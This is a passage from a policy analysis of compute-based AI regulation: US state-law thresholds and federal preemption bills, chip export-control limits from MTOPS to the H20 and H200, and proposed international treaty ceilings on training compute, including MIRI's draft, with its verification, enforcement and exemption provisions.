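Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulators should focus first on the company, and decide which companies to cover by a feature of the business, such as annual spending on AI research and development. They think much of the risk comes from how a developer conducts itself across all its models, including how it protects its secrets and uses systems it hasn't released. They also doubt that training compute will remain a reliable proxy. Financial regulators already supervise large banks as institutions. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups.

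The state laws adopt only part of this idea. Revenue matters only once a company has crossed the compute threshold. A firm with $100 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under any of them. A company-based law would cover that firm, along with the small, capable models it had distilled from larger ones.

A spending test would miss a dangerous model that a small company built cheaply, and a compute threshold could miss it too. In SB 53, California's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

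A spending figure also depends on accounting. A company could stay under the threshold by recording new chips as general infrastructure or buying research from a partner, without changing its programme much. Revenue is harder to disguise because auditors check it, but a company's sales may have little to do with what it can build.

Lawmakers could combine the approaches by covering any company above a spending threshold and any model above a compute threshold. Each threshold would cover some cases the other missed. But the combined rule would regulate more companies, including some whose models are harmless, and California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

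### Federal attempts to override the states

As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law or any statute overriding the three state laws. The first big attempt to override state laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

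Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could displace conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that neither the president nor the commission can displace state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

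A narrower proposal is before Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations, and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the three state laws, though "new" could be read to exempt duties already in force.

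*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objected to the freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

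In November 2026 Trahan released an outline that would turn the bill into a minimum standard, leaving more protective state laws in place. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte. If the new version required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, that deadline would replace California's 15-day one, while Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones. Thresholds would be harder to compare, because a state law with a lower compute figure but smaller fines might be more protective for some models and less protective for others.

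## Performance limits on exported chips and computers

The United States has required licences to export fast computers since the Cold War, long before anyone proposed capping AI training. Formally, exceeding the performance limit only triggers the need for a licence. But the limit can work as a ceiling if officials apply a "presumption of denial", under which they refuse nearly every application. Under case-by-case review, many sales may go ahead. Officials can switch between these policies without changing the limit.

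### The supercomputer limits

In the 1990s the US Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 it also sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to close allies in Tier 1 needed no licence, and exports to Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea had almost no chance of getting one. Most of the debate was about Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

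The table shows the Tier 3 limits, except in the first two rows, which predate the tiers. It draws on McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), and on three Commerce Department rules: *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), from the Bureau of Export Administration, and *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), from the same bureau after it was renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

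| Date | Licence needed above | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and more applications |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | A Stanford study's conclusion that faster machines had become uncontrollable |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Availability abroad and harm to US firms |
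| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Continuing advances in the computer industry |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left, but the law required a limit |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Powerful servers would soon be on sale everywhere |
| April 2006 | New measure: weighted teraflops | International agreement to replace the formula |
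| September 2016 | A higher limit in weighted teraflops | International agreement to raise it |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in seven increases, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS. Some increase was unavoidable, because by 2004 an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS and the 1996 limits would have covered many of the computers in an electronics shop.

The reasons for particular increases were often weak. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined several of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence for its main conclusion. For the 2002 increase, officials had predicted that ten manufacturers would soon be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten, and its *Export Controls* (2002) reported that only Unisys was making one. The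 old limit was also blocking few exports. The government approved 15 of the 16 licence applications that exporters made in 2001 for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS.

Defence officials told GAO that they based the new level on the market and on what they thought the government could control, not on military uses. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers, and the new limit was nineteen times higher. Supporters of looser controls could reply that computers with militarily useful speeds had become impossible to control. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, a speed that any new office computer could soon exceed. On either view, the limit stayed in force mainly because the government raised it to allow sales it had once restricted.

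The MTOPS limit also had the problem that it applied to single machines, and a buyer could link several smaller ones into a cluster. For this reason GAO had already judged the controls ineffective in December 2000. The State Department agreed, but a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The later measure, weighted teraflops, counts trillions of calculations per second on numbers of 64 bits or more. This suits scientific computing but would be a poor measure for AI, which mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

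Until 2000 the limit also depended on the buyer. Under the 1996 rule, a Russian company could buy a 5,000-MTOPS computer without a licence, but a weapons laboratory couldn't. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences and installed them at Sarov, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. Washington wanted them back, but after two years of negotiation Russia instead moved them to a new commercial computing centre in Sarov. A similar distinction returned in 2003, when BIS removed the licence requirement for exporting general-purpose processors to civilian buyers in China and Russia but kept it for military buyers.

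### Chips made to fit the line

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, in order, according to BIS, to limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". The control uses a score that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same score (624 × 8). Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different kind of arithmetic.

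The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-rate threshold made sense because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. But the rule didn't cover a chip that fell below either threshold, so Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and the H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

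| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. To stop companies from dividing a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the buyer to join together, BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Controls on data-centre chips now began at a TPP of 4,800 whatever the density, at 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Below 4,800, the controls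 covered a chip only if its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the new thresholds, much as navies once designed warships to treaty limits. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. It performs 148 trillion operations per second, and at 150 trillion it would have reached the TPP threshold.

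The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but it is faster for some work. To write text for a single user, a chip has to read all of a dense model's parameters from memory for every token. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, that means reading 70 gigabytes per token. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens per second, while the original H100 reads about 3,350 and can produce at most 48. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once or trains a model, because arithmetic speed then matters more. TPP does not measure memory speed, so it understates how useful the H20 is to a company that mostly runs finished models.

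In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, although the published TPP limits had not changed. Three months later the government agreed to grant licences.

### Country quotas that never applied

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025, would have limited how much computing power whole countries could import. The United States and 18 close allies had no quota, and China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Each country in between could import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027. In H100s, this was:

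790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

Because the quota counted performance, newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could have imported only about 22,000 of them. But even a strict limit on chips doesn't limit the size of a training run, because the owner can run them for longer.

The rule also had exceptions that would have let a country import far more chips than its quota. A single buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the quota, so thirty such buyers could bring in more chips in a year than the quota allowed in three. Companies with special approval could install up to 320,000 in one country by the end of 2027, also outside its quota.

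Chip companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally repeal it until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The quotas thus stayed in the regulations for 22 months, though BIS acknowledged that the government "never enforced" them, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

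### The H200 and the volumes shipped

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China if the US government received a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra reported. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and almost seven times that of the H20.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. It kept the 4,800 threshold but changed how BIS reviews some chips above it. For sales to China, chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, within 1 per cent of the limit. The government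 seems to have chosen the new limit to fit existing chips, unlike in 2023, when Nvidia designed a chip to fit the limit.

BIS made it harder to repeat what Nvidia had done with the A800 and H20. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exporters must explain any later change to a chip's specifications. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number of units that American customers have received.

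Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) that H200 deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, although more buyers had licences. China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. According to James in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

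By November the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so American controls were no longer holding these chips back. The 600,000 chips had a combined performance about twelve times the diffusion rule's quota for a middle-group country.

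Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the figure covers the whole Hopper generation of chips, not only the H200. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

### The same chip for different buyers

The licensing rule for an H200 depends on the buyer's location, parent company and intended use. The table shows the rules as of December 2026 for chips leaving the United States. It combines the January rule with the November changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes them.

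| Buyer | Requirement |
|---|---|
| German company in Germany | Normally no licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence, with case-by-case review |
| American company in Malaysia | No licence, but the exporter must report each month |
| Chinese company in China | Licence, with case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| The same Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
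| Chinese military buyer | Licence, with a presumption of denial, because the sale cannot meet the January conditions |

Under the rules in the fourth and fifth rows, a Chinese company has had a better chance since January of getting H200s for Shanghai than for its office in Frankfurt. Case-by-case review covers only buyers located in China or Macau, while the older presumption of denial still applies to Chinese companies' offices elsewhere.

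A Chinese company could also rent chips abroad. In October 2023 BIS required a licence for chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't make clear whether this covered a foreign data centre that rented out computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and their data centres served customers in China.

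Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s or H200s). At half speed, this many chips perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about ten months, so a Chinese company can still rent enough for a substantial training run. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company renting 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites would seem to stay below it. Training one large model across those sites would be difficult, but the company could run a copy of a finished model at each.

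The rule also requires a data centre to get permission if it starts providing Chinese companies with computing above the limit after its chips arrive, even if it took no part in the original export. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips could also train a language model, so this exemption depends on someone checking what the customer runs. GAO found in 2002 that such checks were difficult, with more than 700 still outstanding in China. Some treaty proposals would track the chips themselves.

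BIS maintains that its 2023 wording always covered rented computing, which would make years of apparently lawful business illegal. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which treated providing computing capacity as a service outside the export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which it would hardly have needed if it already had those powers.

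### Whether the limits slowed Chinese developers

Chinese executives have described the controls as a serious constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Both men have an interest in looser controls. The growth of rented computing in Southeast Asia is better evidence, because companies able to buy the same chips at home would have had less reason to send so much work abroad.

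There is also good evidence that the limits did not keep Chinese companies from building strong models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia made to fit the 2022 limits. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. More recently, The Indian Express described a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation barred from export to China. Nobody can tell from the patterns whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, which seemed to be legal at the time. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

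These findings are compatible, because a developer can train one good model on a few thousand chips and still lack enough to train larger models, run more experiments and serve millions of users. The controls probably made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies without setting a maximum size for their models. How much this delayed them is uncertain, because efficient training methods can make up for some missing chips and nobody knows how the same companies would have done with unrestricted access to chips.

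The effect became harder to measure in 2026, when Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to encourage the use of Chinese processors, even though Chinese technology companies wanted more computing power. Part of any shortage since then is the result of China's own choice. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that keeping American chips out of China would help its Chinese competitors. Beijing's decision supports his argument somewhat, but it also suggests that offering to sell the chips again may not reverse that effect.

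## Proposed international ceilings on training compute

A treaty could limit how large a model anyone may train, in every country at once. Export controls set no such limit, though they can make chips scarce in one country. Several groups have proposed ceilings ranging from 10^24 FLOP, less than some developers were using by 2024, to 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. No government has adopted any of them.

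### The rival figures

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22 FLOP. The aim is to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely.

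An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), called for a ban above a threshold that the parties would agree on. *A Narrow Path* (2025), a later plan by Miotti and colleagues, gives figures, and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives similar ones. The table takes both sets of figures from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

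| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, but see below |
| Training monitored or licensed above | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Post-training | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capabilities | – | – |
| Computing speed banned above | – | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | – |
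| Computing speed monitored or licensed above | 16 H100s | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | – |

The 10^25 FLOP figure in the last column is uncertain as a ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop training above a critical threshold, but they mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of what regulatory proposals often cite, and they say that crossing it is a reason for closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap reads the number as a ban, and because he co-wrote both papers, his reading may well reflect what the group intended.

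A limit on computing speed can be stricter than the accompanying limit on total compute. A cluster running nonstop at 10^19 FLOP/s, the limit in Miotti and colleagues' plan, would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations. A developer that wanted to finish within a year could therefore reach only about 3 × 10^26. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would let a cluster reach 10^27 in about four months.

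### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but proposes limiting compute instead because officials can check it in advance. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a safe limit is hard to choose because researchers can't reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. They can predict from small experiments how much its errors in predicting text will shrink, as long as the algorithms and data quality stay the same, but they can't tell from those errors whether it will have practical abilities such as doing AI research unaided. MIRI therefore calls its own ceiling a gamble that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

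Given that uncertainty, MIRI set the ceiling below the leading models of 2025, even though it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The margin also allows for the one or two years MIRI assumed an agreement would take to come into force, and for training becoming more efficient in the meantime. A run at the ceiling would cost around $1 million.

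By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP each. Anyone could download many of these models, and no treaty could recall those copies. The draft lets people keep using the models but bans training any of them further with more than 10^23 FLOP, to prevent anyone from turning an old model into a much stronger one.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the ceiling of 10^24 in two years. A small laboratory could therefore do modest experiments without asking permission, while an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters this small.

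### From declaration to breach

Under the draft, an Executive Council sets policy and a technical body carries it out. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions.

Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each country would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. It would give the technical body a register of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Companies would keep ownership of their chips and could keep running existing models. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

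Larkmoor's original plan, the 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP model for software engineering, is 14 times the ceiling. Relabelling the model as a specialised tool or a research prototype, or moving the work to a non-profit institute, wouldn't exempt it, because the draft bans any training run above the ceiling, whatever the model is for and whoever trains it. The draft therefore closes most of the loopholes that a narrower law leaves open.

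Suppose Larkmoor instead plans a model with 20 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This run is legal with permission. Before starting, Larkmoor must submit its code and compute estimate, and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then both approve the run in writing. They also check that Larkmoor uses only techniques on an approved list. *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, another version of the same text, instead lets the developer go ahead if the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though the agency can give itself more time.

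The limits still depend on whether a run counts as training or post-training. Larkmoor could ask to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model, but it couldn't use that much to improve a model from before the agreement, so it would have a reason to present a heavily rebuilt old model as a new one. The draft also bans "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP without specifying whether successive runs on one model add up. Larkmoor could ask for five runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. The inspectors could refuse, so the outcome would depend more on their judgement than on the numerical limit.

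During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements help confirm what the chips are doing, and officials can rerun part of a declared job to check that the result matches. If none of this provides enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

A country that suspects a hidden project can request an inspection. If the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, which seems to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence agencies to make up for this. A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order closer monitoring, make the country give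 up hardware or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities. It must have credible evidence, publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended. The council reviews the action, but the member doesn't need its permission first. Consensus would also make it hard for the council to rule against the United States or China. Enforcement against either country depends on what the other is prepared to do alone, and both have nuclear weapons.

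### How efficiency wears a ceiling down

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a fixed ceiling allows what would take this much compute today:

equivalent compute = ceiling × g^t

The table applies this to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Its last column shows how long it would take before an ability that needs 10^24 FLOP today needs only 10^22, at which point a developer could train a model with that ability without declaring it.

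| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 years |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of gains in training efficiency range from 3 to 60 times a year. Scher and colleagues use the lowest figure, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, though MIRI's later explanation adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend. A gain of 60 times a year seems unlikely to continue for three years, but a single year of it would undo more than two years of progress in enforcement that assumes gains of 3 times a year. A ceiling of 10^24 would then allow what takes 6 × 10^25 today.

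Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of gains at the slower rate. An invention of that size could make a ceiling unsafe before officials could react.

To slow this down, MIRI's draft would ban research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The ban is probably the most controversial part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues themselves call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They include it because a ceiling on compute alone would let models keep improving through better algorithms. They think it is practical because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers. But governments would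 find it harder to check what researchers are studying than to count chips, and a small team could work on a new method with ordinary computers.

The technical body would also test models trained below the ceiling to learn whether it needs to be lowered. Its director could lower the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the rules from political pressure to loosen them. The same requirement also makes it hard to lower a ceiling that has become too high, because either the United States or China could refuse.

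Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the ceiling regularly, using a broad set of capability tests. When a model matched an earlier one with less compute, the panel could lower the ceiling. If developers had needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score and one of them then reached it with 4 × 10^24, the panel might cut the ceiling by 60 per cent, plus a margin for errors in the tests. The tests would only have to show how much ability a given amount of compute now produces, whereas under a direct limit on capabilities they would have to reveal every danger. But they can show this only after someone has trained the more efficient model, so the panel would always lower the ceiling a little late.

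### Hidden chips

Lowering the ceiling keeps the restraint in place but makes it harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling the chips in monitored data centres, tracking newly made chips and finding undeclared chips. Inspectors can always cut the power to a monitored data centre. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. Finding undeclared chips fails first as the ceiling falls, because a smaller cluster can then exceed it.

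The next table combines their findings on detection with the time a hidden cluster would need to reach three of the proposed ceilings. The times are based on MIRI's assumed speed per chip.

| Hidden H100s | What outsiders might notice | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant on a small building | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
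| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | Little; it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |

Enforcement of a 10^27 ceiling could thus rely largely on satellites, but a cluster the size of a shipping container could break MIRI's ceiling within four months. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this is a single study with public data and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a government deliberately hiding a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites, which would weaken any rule based on cluster size.

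Sales records can help inspectors find chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If a treaty kept new chips out of secret sites, the hidden stock would also wear out, since chips usually stay useful for only a few years. This would help inspectors only if the chips wore out faster than training became more efficient. If efficiency even tripled each year, they probably wouldn't, because a country could lose half of its hidden chips annually and still be able to train better models.

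Governments could also change the chips. With current methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so MIRI's draft allows inspectors to restrict those connections. A proposal from October 2026 would go further and have factories make only chips unsuited to training. Such chips could run models for the public without anyone checking every job. But the change would not affect the millions of chips already in use, and the distinction between training and running a model may not last. Reinforcement learning already consists largely of having a model produce answers, which these chips would do well. A model that reasons at length could also become more dangerous on them without further training.

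### Who may exceed the ceiling

The technical body in MIRI's draft could exempt activities it considers safe, and the draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt project could train above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. In the main version, the United States and China can each veto an exemption, while the version from If Anyone Builds It requires two-thirds of the governing council to approve it. A veto lets one cautious country stop a dangerous project, but it also lets a country block a rival's harmless medical model out of spite. A two-thirds vote prevents one country from blocking a project alone, but the majority could exempt a project that the remaining members thought might kill them.

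Exemptions by purpose also bring back the problem of labels. An exemption for a narrow model that reads X-rays is easy to justify, but a general model that reads X-rays, medical journals and patients' questions is also a medical technology. The draft's best protection against this problem is that inspectors would see the code and data as well as the application form.

Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft covers armed forces, but with lighter inspection. At sensitive sites, the technical body may rely more on automatic monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues accept that other countries may find this unfair. Lighter inspection would also make the rules hardest to check in the places where a government would most likely break them. Barnett adds that even an honest government would suffer, because it couldn't prove to its rivals that a closed military site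 contained nothing illegal.

A more ambitious exemption would create a laboratory that all the parties share. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which could do advanced work above the cap that applied to everyone else. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at a human level across all cognitive tasks.) A single laboratory would have no competitors, so it could work slowly and stop when it found a problem. Governments might also accept a ban more readily if they had a share in what the laboratory produced.

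The objection to letting an international team exceed the cap is that the danger comes from the model, whoever trains it. If nobody knows how to control a system above the cap, an international team doesn't either. And if the cap is low enough for the team to pass it safely, every country will ask why its own scientists can't do the same. This objection is convincing if the team starts work on the day the ban begins, but weaker if it waits for better safety methods. Scher and colleagues have something closer to the latter in mind, since they list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban.

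### When the ceiling should end

MIRI's draft has no end date. Its other suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include several years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and expert agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

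Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its goal would be achieved and the treaty would lapse. Their provisions for ending obligations were mainly for countries that wanted to leave early. Finke assumes that a compute ceiling would rise in steps and asks what condition should trigger each step. A good condition would reflect the real level of risk, even when companies were trying hard to satisfy it on paper. It would also have to be easy to verify and leave governments some control over their own affairs.

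These aims conflict. Everyone can tell when a fixed period has ended, but the date doesn't show whether AI has become safe, and developers might spend the last year preparing for a race. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might reject its verdict, especially if they cared more about unemployment and the experts cared more about extinction. Finke recommends combining the two, with a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. This postpones the hardest decision until people know more and gives the organisation time to earn some trust.

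Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, compared with twelve months in MIRI's draft. Governments would find Finke's terms easier to sign, but they could also abandon them more easily. The four-month figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond. Finke wants members to be able to stay ahead of an outsider, while MIRI wants to prevent a country that leaves from building anything dangerous.

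### Politics, cost and power

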